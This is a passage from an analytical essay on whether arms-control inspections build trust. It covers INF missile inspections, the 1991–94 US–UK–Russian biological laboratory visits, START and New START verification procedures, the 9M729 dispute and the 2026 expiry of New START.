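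However, trusting a counterpart to answer honestly is different from trusting his government. George Connell, Englund's fellow commander at Votkinsk, told the *Boston Globe* in 1989 that he was paid to be sceptical and that "everything is suspect". About twenty years after the last SS-20 was destroyed, he told The Moscow Times that he had the greatest respect for the Soviet officers he had worked with, and called Medvedev a true gentleman, but that he was not optimistic about future cooperation because of the Russian government's mindset. In the same period Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister, dismissed American assurances about missile defence with the words "Gorbachev believed, but we don't."

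The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which succeeded the inspection agency, told The Moscow Times that "growing trust" had allowed the two countries to go on dismantling weapons together through changes in the international climate. The INF inspections did lead to such work, and some of the same people took part. But the United States also paid billions of dollars for it, mostly for work in Russia, at a time when Russia was short of money. When the Russian economy recovered, Anatoly Antonov, a deputy defence minister, said that the need for cooperation was much smaller. If trust had been the main reason for the cooperation, Russia's recovery should not have made so much difference.

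### What a run of clean inspections proved

If inspections had built trust between the governments, each should have become less insistent on its right to inspect, but neither did in the first three years. Both visited every closed site, although they could have skipped any, and Washington fought for the X-ray machine. The quota for short-notice visits fell from 20 a year to 15 and then 10, but the negotiators had written those numbers into the treaty in 1987, so the decline does not show that trust had grown.

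This evidence is not decisive, since agencies tend to use the powers they have. American officials were also negotiating a larger treaty on long-range weapons and wanted the experience and precedent that inspections would provide. Even an official who had become confident of Soviet compliance might have advised keeping inspections until that treaty was finished.

The learning model from the first section helps explain why a run of clean inspections might have changed so little. In that model, a clean inspection raises trust only if a cheat might fail it, and INF inspectors could visit only declared sites. Suppose an American official in 1988 put the chance that the Soviets were honest at 0.30. He split the remaining 0.70 equally between the chance that they would cheat by returning missiles to a declared base and the chance that they would cheat by hiding missiles where inspectors could not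 go.

Clean visits are evidence only against the first kind of cheat. With the odds calculated above for missiles at one declared base, 185 clean visits over thirteen years would raise the official's belief in Soviet honesty from 0.30 to 0.41. Even if inspectors never missed anything at a declared site, his belief could not rise above 0.46, because the second kind of cheat would pass every inspection.

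By 1990, some forty clean short-notice visits would have raised the official's belief that the Soviet government was honest to about 0.33. He might think that an honest government would have kept quiet about its allies' SS-23 missiles one time in five, on the grounds that the treaty did not cover them, and a dishonest one half the time. Discovering the missiles would then cut his belief to 0.17, well below where he started. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance between the two kinds of evidence is real. Each clean visit was weak evidence of honesty because a cheat would probably have passed it too, whereas the concealed missiles were stronger evidence of dishonesty because honest governments seldom hide such things.

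In an interview in autumn 1988, Lajoie said that inspectors came back with more confidence about compliance "at that particular site", and that the treaty did not allow inspections anytime, anywhere. He hoped that better knowledge of Soviet forces might eventually make the relationship more predictable. The inspections were best suited to providing this predictability, which is closer to reliance than to trust.

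Of the four claims, the INF record best supports the idea that verification substitutes for trust. Governments that remained suspicious of each other destroyed 2,692 missiles on schedule and dealt with disputes along the way. Verification built trust mainly among the people who carried it out. There is little sign that it displaced trust, although the X-ray dispute could only have arisen under an inspection regime. Soviet–American relations did improve in these years, but Soviet power was also collapsing in Eastern Europe and then at home, so it is hard to credit the inspectors with much of the improvement.

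The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, seven months after the last missiles were eliminated. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over its duties under the treaty, and short-notice inspections continued at the treaty's yearly rates. The right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, thirteen years after the treaty came into force. The negotiators had set that limit in advance, so it did not reflect a judgment in 2001 that the two sides could trust each other. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under the later treaty on long-range missiles, but neither country could still send a team to a former INF base at a few hours' notice. The ban had no end date, so each government then had to check compliance with its own satellites and intelligence, as Washington later did in its dispute with Moscow over a new cruise missile, the 9M729.

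## Visits to biological laboratories, 1991 to 1994

INF inspectors looked for objects of known length that had no peaceful use. But a biological weapon begins as a living culture, and much of the equipment used to grow it can also make vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but has no inspection system. American, British and Soviet (later Russian) specialists nevertheless visited one another's laboratories in the early 1990s, and the visits appear to have deepened suspicion.

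### A ban without inspectors

Britain proposed the convention, and the British draft banned research and provided for on-site verification. American and Soviet negotiators dropped both provisions from the final text, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Leonard, who had been the chief American negotiator, explains in *An Essential First Step* that states agreed to outlaw the weapons but that verification is very difficult in this field.

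The convention lets a state keep germs and toxins if it can justify their types and quantities for peaceful purposes, including protection against disease. A vaccine factory can therefore legitimately grow dangerous bacteria in steel tanks behind airlocks, as a weapons factory does. Laboratories that test gas masks and laboratories that test bombs may both need a sealed chamber for spraying germs into the air. Peaceful and military work differ in quantities, strains and purpose, but a visitor cannot see purpose. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have since made a general argument about technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

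In late 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, its Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the weapons programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, including at least seven or eight plants that could together start making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. Such a plant might hold no weapons on the day of a visit. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed 68 people at Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Western experts correctly suspected a laboratory leak (The Guardian, 2001).

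### The Soviet institutes, January 1991

In late October 1989, around the time that Shevardnadze admitted to the Krasnoyarsk radar, Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He directed a Leningrad institute that belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Biopreparat had 25,000 employees in the 1980s, according to The Spectator (1993). Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and Shevardnadze as many as fifteen times to close the Soviet biological weapons programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, but Leitenberg finds that Politburo documents prove he knew of it.

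Under this pressure Gorbachev invited an American and British team to visit Biopreparat sites. David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who took part in all the visits on both sides, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that the long negotiations over terms gave the Soviet side time to clean up the institutes and prepare cover stories. Ken Alibek (then Kanatjan Alibekov), Biopreparat's first deputy director, received the team and later defected to the United States. In *Biohazard* he confirms the cover stories and adds that the bus driver had been told not to hurry.

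Kelly and Alibek disagree about who chose the four institutes. Kelly says the visitors wanted them because Pasechnik knew them well. Alibek says his superior, General Yuri Kalinin, told him to decide which sites Biopreparat could "sacrifice". Both accounts could be true of the Leningrad institute, which Alibek offered because he expected the visitors to demand it. The other three specialised in bacteria (Obolensk), viruses (Koltsovo) and the immune system (Lyubuchany), according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation.

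The director at Obolensk told the visitors they could see anything, but might have to spend two weeks in quarantine if they entered some laboratories. Alibek, who had ordered the buildings disinfected beforehand, writes that the visitors could have walked through in shirtsleeves. Kelly records that the hosts used quarantine to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and the main aerosol test chambers. In one dark room, where the bulb had supposedly failed, Christopher Davis of the British team took out a torch, and his Soviet guide tried to seize it. When Davis finally used it, he saw dents in the walls like those left by explosions. The guide said workmen had made them with hammers while fitting the door.

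Kelly writes that technical staff at Koltsovo admitted to research on smallpox and that senior officials then contradicted them. Alibek does not mention the admission. He remembers being relieved that the visitors had brought no instruments that could detect the virus, and says the hosts kept the visitors on the ground floor, below the virus laboratories. In Leningrad someone asked about a large milling machine, and the deputy director said it ground salt. Biopreparat reported to its superiors that it had given nothing away. If Kelly is right, that report was false, and Alibek either never heard of the admission or left it out.

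On 6 February 1991 President Bush reported to Congress that the Soviet Union "continues to be in violation" of the convention, in a passage quoted by the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson. The US government had reported the same thing every year since 1984, so the finding cannot have come from the visits. The visits mainly led the specialists to believe Pasechnik more, after British officials had at first treated his story with caution. Kelly says that the visits confirmed his account of these institutes and gave the specialists more confidence in what he said about others.

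### The Soviet team in America, December 1991

The Soviet government wanted visits in return, and in December 1991 thirteen Soviet specialists toured four American sites. Three of the sites had contributed to the American biological weapons programme before President Nixon ended it in 1969. The fourth, in Pennsylvania, made vaccines. Alibek, who was on the tour, says he could see no military connection there, but Kelly calls it a contractor that supplied vaccines for military use.

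Before the team left, Soviet military intelligence showed its members satellite photographs of suspicious American buildings. One of them told Alibek that Kalinin had instructed him to "come back with evidence that the Americans are making weapons". At Fort Detrick in Maryland the team insisted on seeing a building that the intelligence officer had taken for a test chamber. It contained a pile of grey powder, which the Americans said was salt for the roads. The Soviet colonel in charge tasted some and agreed. Salt had also been the explanation in Leningrad, where it was a lie, and visitors who expected to be deceived had reason to doubt it in both places.

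In Arkansas another officer stopped the bus and climbed a water tower to check that it really was a water tower. Alibek noticed a layer of dust on the floor under the waste tanks and a notebook with entries from 1973. He had learned at Fort Detrick that the Americans had two anthrax specialists, compared with two thousand in the Soviet Union. He decided that the Americans no longer made biological weapons. Lev Sandakchiev, the director of the Koltsovo institute, had already concluded in Utah that nothing was going on there, but the colonel thought the tour was "eyewash".

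Kalinin and a colleague then added a summary to the team's report, claiming that its observations proved the United States had a weapons programme. It went to the Kremlin with a recommendation to continue Russia's offensive research. Kelly writes that the Soviet side claimed the United States had a mothballed capability, which he calls an obvious attempt to match the Western charges. But he also lists what the team saw, including old fermenters, storage bunkers, derelict lines for filling weapons, and test grids that still worked. A Soviet officer, whose own country kept plants in reserve, could easily have taken these for a reserve.

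Alibek's story has weaknesses as evidence. He defected within a year and wrote it in the United States, where he had reason to present the Americans as honest and himself as open to persuasion. Moscow's suspicion also had one real source, since until mid-1971 American agencies had used a double agent to feed Soviet intelligence false reports of a secret weapons programme. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials about the deception, concluded that it did not influence the decision to break the convention.

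### The 1992 statement and the visits it produced

Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia after the Soviet Union broke up, banned offensive biological research by decree on 11 April 1992. That August, after new information from a defector, the American and British governments complained that Russia was still not complying. Senior officials from the three countries met in Moscow in September. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), Russian deputy foreign minister Grigory Berdennikov spoke of past Soviet violations at a news conference afterwards. He had escorted the Soviet team around America nine months earlier.

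The three governments published a joint statement on 14 September. In the text reproduced in the State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), Russia agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with unrestricted access, samples, interviews and recordings, as long as visitors respected commercial secrets. For military sites, the governments agreed only that a working group would discuss visits. Leitenberg writes that the statement committed Russia to opening its Defence Ministry facilities, but the text doesn't contain that commitment. Russia could therefore keep its military laboratories closed without breaking a specific promise.

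*Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992) reports that American officials told reporters they were convinced of Yeltsin's sincerity but still wanted proof that the programme had ended. One official doubted that the Russians at the talks knew all the facts. Shevardnadze had left Washington with the same doubt about the radar. General Valentin Yevstigneyev, who in Alibek's account had sworn that no foreigner would enter the military sites, told the press in Moscow that Russia too had questions to ask.

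In November 1992 American and British observers attended a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. They ended up asking the questions while the Russian inquirers watched. The inquiry found nothing improper, and the observers left deeply frustrated. They visited four more sites between 5 and 16 October 1993 and between 10 and 21 January 1994 (dates from Hansard, the British parliamentary record). At three of these sites they found hardened buildings for large-scale production, aerosol test chambers and space for weapons-filling lines. These findings suggested work since 1975, when the convention came into force, but none was what Kelly calls a smoking gun.

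The visitors were entitled to only four sites, so the boundaries of each site mattered. Two of the plants shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors also suspected. The Russians defined a site by legal ownership, and offered to open the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up visits to other sites.

The Russians made their return visits in February and March 1994. Two were to plants owned by Pfizer, the American drug company, one of them on the site of an anthrax factory that the United States had built in the Second World War. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. In Liverpool the Russians visited Evans Medical, which they suspected of making anthrax. It had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. Kelly says the firm comfortably showed that it had never done anything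 illegal, but he doesn't say whether the Russians believed it. The transparency–security trade-off was particularly awkward here because a private company had to reveal its secrets to give governments the answers they wanted.

In 1994 the sides discussed rules that would have limited future visits to two days each, with objectives agreed in advance. The Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes, but Russia's eventual account fell well short of what they expected. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for the failure of the talks. Kelly also blames Western governments, which had other business with Russia that seemed easier to settle. The exchanges ended with a letter in April 1996 from the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, to the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, who never answered it.

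### Why the visits did not settle the matter

The most obvious explanation for the visitors' growing suspicion is that the Soviet Union, and perhaps Russia after it, was hiding a real programme. The evidence for this is strong up to 1992, since it includes Politburo documents and the testimony of the man who ran the deception. If so, the visits would not count against the claim that verification builds trust, because the hosts were not complying.

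An invented example shows why the hosts' absurd excuses did more damage to trust than their refusals. Suppose a visitor thinks Obolensk is equally likely to be a defence laboratory or a weapons laboratory. The host closes some rooms, which a defence laboratory might do half the time and a weapons laboratory nine times in ten. The visitor's estimate of the probability that Obolensk is a defence laboratory falls from 0.50 to 0.36. Then he hears the story about the hammers. If one defence laboratory in twenty would tell such a story, and one weapons laboratory in two, his estimate falls to 0.05. A refusal is weak evidence because honest hosts also have secrets, but they have much less need of absurd excuses.

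Hidden weapons work explains what happened in 1994 less well. Kelly says that Obolensk had by then turned partly to legitimate work because its money had run out. He thought it "remotely possible" that Russia had ended its programme, and Leitenberg writes that nobody outside knows when, or whether, it did. If the programme had ended, the visits failed to show it, perhaps because the rules limited what visitors could do. In 1991 they could not study documents, and they gave up on taking samples after Alibek warned that permission might take time. If so, verification can build trust, but only when visitors have enough time and access to confirm that an honest host is telling the truth.

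The weakness of this argument is that the 1992 statement had already promised samples, interviews and unrestricted access. Officials narrowed these rights in a 1993 agreement on commercial secrets and again in the 1994 talks. Better drafting might have prevented the disputes over boundaries, but it could not have made the Russian military willing to open its laboratories.

The remaining possibility is that an ambiguous building only confirms what the visitor already believes, as Krass feared clean inspections would when officials presume cheating. Verification would then build no trust even when the host is honest. The American tour partly fits this explanation, since the colonel was no more convinced at the end than at the beginning. But Alibek also arrived suspicious, after years in a service that did not believe Nixon's renunciation at all, and he changed his mind. Kalinin had decided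 what the report should say before the team left, so the false summary is evidence of his interests and not of the effects of ambiguity.

Ambiguity was still a problem on both sides. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American biodefence research was close to the limits of what the convention allowed. According to diplomats cited in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002), the United States had not mentioned this work in its annual declarations. A Russian inspector who had come across it would have had good reason to ask questions, even if all of it was defensive.

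Other governments negotiated a protocol from 1995 to 2001 that would have added inspections to the convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying that it would "not enhance our confidence in compliance" and would put national security and business information at risk (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). Kelly thinks that the American drug industry's anger over the Pfizer visits contributed to the decision. That December, less than two hours before a review conference was due to close, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. The conference broke up without a final declaration.

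Meanwhile, Western governments also gained access to the civilian institutes by paying for their conversion to peaceful work. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* describes joint research projects between former weapons scientists and Americans. Leitenberg, writing in 2014, says that such programmes gave outsiders access and assurance that the institutes were doing legitimate work. Kelly, writing in 2002, conceded only that they had built some confidence, and said they rarely revealed anything about the past. If Leitenberg is right, years of working alongside the Russians provided assurance that a few days of questioning could not, although Russia also had a financial reason to let these visitors in. The three main military laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014.

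## Strategic arms inspections and the end of the treaties, 1991 to 2026

While American, British and Russian biologists were failing to convince one another, inspections of long-range missiles were becoming routine, and they continued, with one gap, until 2020. They began under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which President Bush and Gorbachev signed in Moscow on 31 July 1991. The Soviet Union broke up five months later, and the treaty came into force only in December 1994, after Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had agreed to give up the Soviet weapons on their territory. The treaty allowed the United States and Russia 6,000 warheads each, on no more than 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers.

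START I limited its missiles instead of banning them, which made cheating harder to prove than under the INF Treaty. The negotiators therefore kept most of the INF procedures and added others. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, a paper critical of that later treaty, lists twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition under START I. Baseline, elimination and closeout inspections came from the INF Treaty, and American inspectors kept their post at the Votkinsk factory gate. START I also let inspectors look at the front of a missile and count its warheads, which the INF Treaty had not.

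Under START I, each side's total was based on the number of warheads the treaty assigned to each type of missile, not on those counts. Every missile of a given type counted for the assigned number, even if it carried fewer. To check such numbers, the two sides relied heavily on telemetry, the data a missile sends back during a test flight, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

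START I expired on 5 December 2009. Its successor, New START, came into force on 5 February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Under the new rules, each side declared how many warheads each missile actually carried. A missile built for eight might carry only three or four, so inspectors now had to check individual missiles.

| | START I | New START |
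| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1994 to 2009 | 2011 to 2026 |
| Warheads counted per missile | A fixed number for each type | The number actually on it |
| Inspections a year for each side | 28 | 18 |
| Sites open to American inspectors | 70, in four countries | 35, in Russia |
| Watch on the missile factory | Inspectors at the gate | 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves |

The Heritage Foundation thought that very little of START I's verification had survived intact in New START. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supported the new treaty, answered that ten of the treaty's 18 inspections each did the work of two earlier visits, making the new quota equal to the old 28. Even without that adjustment, the Center's figures give American inspectors 0.51 visits a year for each site under New START, up from 0.40 under START I. The loss of inspectors at the factory gate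 was more serious. With two days' notice, American satellites could watch for a missile leaving Votkinsk, but nobody was there to measure what came out.

### One missile, step by step

The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets the rules for checking a single missile. The inspectors arrive in civilian clothes, and at least two of them must speak the host's language. Within four hours of landing, the team leader names the base. The host then has one hour to restrict activity there. No missile may leave, nor may any closed vehicle large enough to hold one. The host may not open closed silos or start fitting or removing warheads.

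The host first declares how many reentry vehicles sit on each deployed missile at the base. A reentry vehicle is the cone-shaped shell that carries a warhead back down through the atmosphere. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains that the inspectors choose one missile only after this declaration. The host therefore has to commit to a number for every missile before it knows which number the inspectors will check.

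If the missile is in a silo, the inspectors first check that the escorts have brought them to the right one. The host supplies the satellite navigation receivers and may use its own navigation system, but the inspectors test the receivers at two known points near the airport and seal them in a case. The reading at the silo must be within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude of the declared position, or about 370 metres north to south. The rules allow this margin even though a neighbouring silo might also fall within it.

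The inspectors watch the silo door open from no more than 50 metres away, and they can insist on proof that no vehicle entering or leaving the area contains a reentry vehicle. The host may show them the front section, the top part of the missile that holds the reentry vehicles, either in the silo or in a building. If the host moves the front section to a building, each inspector has up to three minutes to look down at the missile and confirm that nothing remains on top, and the team follows the transport vehicle and keeps it in sight.

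The inspectors search the building before the host takes off the shroud that protects the front section. The host may then send them out while it prepares the front section, and they watch or seal the exits. It may also cover each reentry vehicle so that the inspectors never see its exact shape or surface. They examine the covers beforehand and measure the hard ones, presumably to make sure none could hide two warheads. Each inspector then has up to 15 minutes, from no more than five metres away, to check that the number of covered objects matches the declared number. Afterwards they search the building, and look under the shroud, for reentry vehicles that the host might have taken off.

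START I had similar rules, set out in the State Department's *START Treaty Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol*. They resemble the INF rule against opening anything smaller than the smallest missile. Inspectors who only need to count warheads do not need to see what one looks like.

### Decoys and the neutron test

A missile may also carry decoys or ballast, which do not count towards the limit, but a covered decoy might look like a warhead. If the host declares that an object is not nuclear, the inspectors can ask the host to demonstrate this, which it may do with a neutron detector. Plutonium emits neutrons, and a kilogram of weapons-grade plutonium emits roughly twenty times as many as the small radioactive source the inspectors use to test the detector.

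The escorts first measure the natural background at least 50 metres from the front section, taking the average of two counts. The object passes if its own average, again from two counts, is no higher than

T = B + 4√B

where B is the background average. If B is 100, the object passes at 140 or below. The margin allows for chance, since neutrons arrive at random and two measurements of the same background will seldom agree. With a background of 100, the difference between two such averages usually varies by about 10, so a harmless object would go over 140 only about three times in 100,000. A result above the limit does not automatically make the object a warhead. The inspectors record it in their report, and the two governments have to deal with it.

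The detector counts neutrons and reveals little else about the object, so it resembles a simple information barrier, a device that shows inspectors the result of a test but not the data behind it. The detector would not work well on a weapon that contained only uranium, which emits very few neutrons. American inspectors first used a new model of it in Russia around the beginning of 2018, according to *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018).

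### Eighteen visits a year

Each side could make ten such visits a year to bases with deployed missiles or bombers ("Type One") and eight to sites that held only non-deployed weapons ("Type Two"). Both sides used all 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By October of the second treaty year, the Americans had made 14 and the Russians 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. The sides also notified each other of changes, such as a missile leaving its silo for repair, and had exchanged more than 2,300 of these notifications by the spring of 2012.

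By early 2023, official American totals counted 328 inspections by the two sides together and more than 25,000 notifications. If both sides had used their full quotas for nine years, they would have made 324 inspections by February 2020, a few weeks before the pandemic stopped the visits. The actual total is therefore what one would expect if both governments had used every visit they were allowed.

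If Russia had 500 deployed missiles, which is near its real number, and 50 of them carried more warheads than it declared, ten random checks a year would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 50. If only five missiles were overloaded, the chance would be 10%. The inspections were therefore good at deterring a large secret build-up but poor at deterring a handful of extra warheads, which would have made little military difference among 1,550.

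According to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the treaty's preamble described a relationship based on "mutual trust, openness, predictability, and cooperation". Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty, described its first year in more practical terms, as "very business-like, pragmatic, and productive". She told reporters that when the Russians announced an inspection, the Americans would announce one about a day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Such reciprocal scheduling can keep a treaty running for years even if neither side thinks well of the other.

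### The missile behind the end of the INF Treaty

In July 2014, thirteen years after the INF inspections ended, the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. American officials did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. Moscow denied the charge and made several of its own, chiefly that American launchers in Romania, built for missile-defence interceptors, could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles.

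Neither side still had the right to inspect the other. The old inspections would probably not have settled much, because they covered only declared sites and this dispute was about how far a new missile could fly. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained the American evidence in November 2018. He said Russia had first tested the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles not meant for use on land. Russia had then tested the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Together, he said, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a range the treaty banned. The NATO allies endorsed the American finding a few days later.

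On 23 January 2019 the Russian Defence Ministry invited foreign military attachés to a park outside Moscow, where it displayed the canister and launcher of the 9M729 missile. General Mikhail Matveyevsky, the head of Russia's missile troops and artillery, said that the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres, ten less than that of an older missile that Washington had accepted. The United States and its main allies stayed away. American officials said, correctly, that a static display could not show how far a missile flies, but their absence also meant that they could not ask questions on the spot. On 1 February Washington announced that it would leave the INF Treaty in six months, and Moscow suspended its participation the next day. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile beyond the treaty's 500-kilometre limit.

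### Podvig's argument about inspections

In the summer of 2018, arms control supporters were proposing an exchange of visits in which Russia would show the 9M729 missile and the United States would show its launchers in Romania. Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, argued that summer that an inspection of the missile would probably make matters worse.

Podvig doubted that seeing the missile would change the minds of American experts, who had concluded without ever seeing it that it could fly too far. They would more likely say that the visit confirmed their analysis, while Russia would go on insisting that the range was below 500 kilometres. In his view, neither side could win on technical grounds because "range capability" was not well defined. At best the dispute would be unchanged, and at worst Russia would have given its accusers better evidence.

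Podvig also thought Russia could not easily admit a mistake. It had apparently tested the missile from the standard launcher of the Iskander, a legal short-range missile, and a strict reading of the treaty would then have required it to destroy all the Iskander launchers. He concluded that an inspection could work only if both governments agreed in advance that Russia would produce the missile and the United States would declare itself satisfied. That would have required a level of trust that did not exist in 2018, and Washington would in effect have had to withdraw its accusation.

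Podvig assumed that Russia had never flown the 9M729 to a forbidden range, which Coats's account later contradicted. The argument does not depend on that assumption, but his condition is stricter than it needs to be. In the 1980s dispute over nuclear tests, the two governments agreed to lower a cable beside a bomb and accept the yield it measured, without first agreeing that the Soviet Union was innocent. The neutron test works the same way, since the negotiators fixed the formula years before anyone pointed a detector at a particular object. Two governments can accept the result of an inspection without trusting each other if they have first agreed what to measure and how to interpret each reading.

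The two governments never agreed on such a method for the 9M729. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before its fuel ran out, so in principle a joint team could have measured the tanks and the engine, or watched a flight with full tanks. Podvig would reply that a government that expects to fail a test will not agree to it, which is the strongest point in his favour. If so, willingness to accept a fair test is itself evidence, as it was when Gorbachev let American scientists work beside a Soviet bomb in 1988.

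The war in Ukraine may eventually have provided evidence of the missile's range. In the autumn of 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at their country more than twenty times since August, and that one of the missiles had flown over 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine has an obvious interest in making this claim, but if it is true, General Matveyevsky's figure was too low by a factor of at least two and a half.

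### How the New START inspections stopped

In March 2020 the two countries paused their inspections because of the pandemic. They kept exchanging data and notifications, and on 3 February 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* records. By then, no inspector had visited a base for almost eleven months. Both governments evidently thought the treaty worth keeping while visits were paused, though they expected them to resume.

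On 8 August 2022, nearly six months into the invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it was temporarily closing its sites to inspection. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, the Foreign Ministry argued that inspections would give the United States a one-sided advantage because Western countries had closed their airspace to Russian inspectors' aircraft, the inspectors had trouble getting transit visas, and sanctions made it difficult to pay for services. Washington denied that anything prevented the Russians from coming. The complaint had some basis, since reciprocity had been part of the bargain since 1987, but treaty commissions exist to remove practical obstacles of this sort. In November, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Moscow also postponed the commission's meeting.

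The State Department declared on 31 January 2023 that Russia's refusal violated the treaty. On 21 February Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies were seeking Russia's defeat. He also complained that Western countries had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones and now wanted to inspect those bases.

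Coe and Vaynman's model predicts this reaction, because access that is harmless in peacetime becomes dangerous when the host believes the visitor is helping someone attack it. In practice, inspectors could have added little, since the Americans already had the bases' coordinates and satellites could see bombers parked in the open. But a government whose bases are under attack is less likely to accept that reasoning. The suspension may also have been meant to punish Washington for arming Ukraine. The Center thought the suspension merely confirmed existing Russian policy.

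On 28 February 2023 Russia stopped sending the treaty's data and notifications. The United States withheld its own data in return, and on 1 June it stopped most notifications and began revoking Russian inspectors' visas. But the State Department (2023) said it would still announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. According to TASS, Moscow and Washington confirmed that month that they would keep exchanging notices of launches and major exercises.

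### Limits without inspectors

Russia said from the beginning that it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits despite the suspension, and the United States said it would too. But without visits or data, the State Department could not certify in its report for 2024 that Russia had complied. Russia had last declared its forces in September 2022, when it had 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. American officials had "high confidence" that it had not exceeded the limits on a large scale in 2024, but they thought it was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would keep to the limits, but declined to discuss the American concerns.

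The report also concedes that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt. By the calculation above, ten looks a year would have had little chance of finding a few overloaded missiles. The data would probably have helped more, because a false declaration has to fit with everything else the other side can see.

Russia's promise about INF missiles followed a similar course. After the treaty collapsed, Putin said that Russia would not deploy ground-launched missiles of the banned range anywhere until the United States did. NATO dismissed this moratorium because in its view Russia had already deployed such a missile, the 9M729. Russia had always called the 9M729 legal, so the two sides never agreed on what the moratorium covered. In October 2020 Putin proposed mutual checks on the 9M729 in Kaliningrad and on American launchers in Europe, but no inspections followed. On 4 August 2025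 the Russian Foreign Ministry said that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, citing American missile deployments in Europe and Asia.

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after its expiry if the United States did the same. President Trump called this a good idea, but his administration never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called for a "new, improved and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension, according to The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends*.

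Axios reported that negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi had discussed informally observing New START's limits for six months. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said it was hard to imagine any informal extension in this field (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Lewis and Stein, both specialists in arms control and security, pointed out that an informal agreement would keep the numbers but drop the definitions and the verification. Lewis said Russia could then do more or less what it wanted, and he suspected the United States could too. He expected American submarines to begin leaving port with more warheads. He also thought the Oreshnik, a new Russian missile stationed in Belarus, broke the old treaty, since Putin treated it as a long-range or an intermediate-range weapon as it suited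 him. Without shared definitions, two governments that intend to keep the same limit can still accuse each other of breaking it because they count different weapons.

### Where talks stand in late 2026

American and Russian officials met in Geneva on 23 February 2026, and the Americans planned to meet a Chinese delegation the next day, according to Fakti.bg (2026), a Bulgarian news site relaying Reuters. Washington wants China in any new treaty. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, and it says they should make large cuts before it accepts limits. Moscow wants to include the British and French arsenals. In August, six months after New START expired, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had declined talks. On 20 October Peskov called the situation extremely dangerous and said that talks had to resume urgently, according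 to *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026), in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô.

Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on in Geneva in 1985, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no date and did not announce arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Xi also proposed regular high-level meetings and a channel for crisis communication, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Their reported proposals did not include inspections.

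### Did the routine leave any trust behind?

American and Soviet, later Russian, inspectors had been visiting each other's missile bases since 1988. Judging by the total of 328 inspections, both governments seem to have kept making visits they could have skipped, as they had under the INF Treaty. Keating and Ruzicka would not count that as trust, though the visits may have continued more from official habit than from suspicion.

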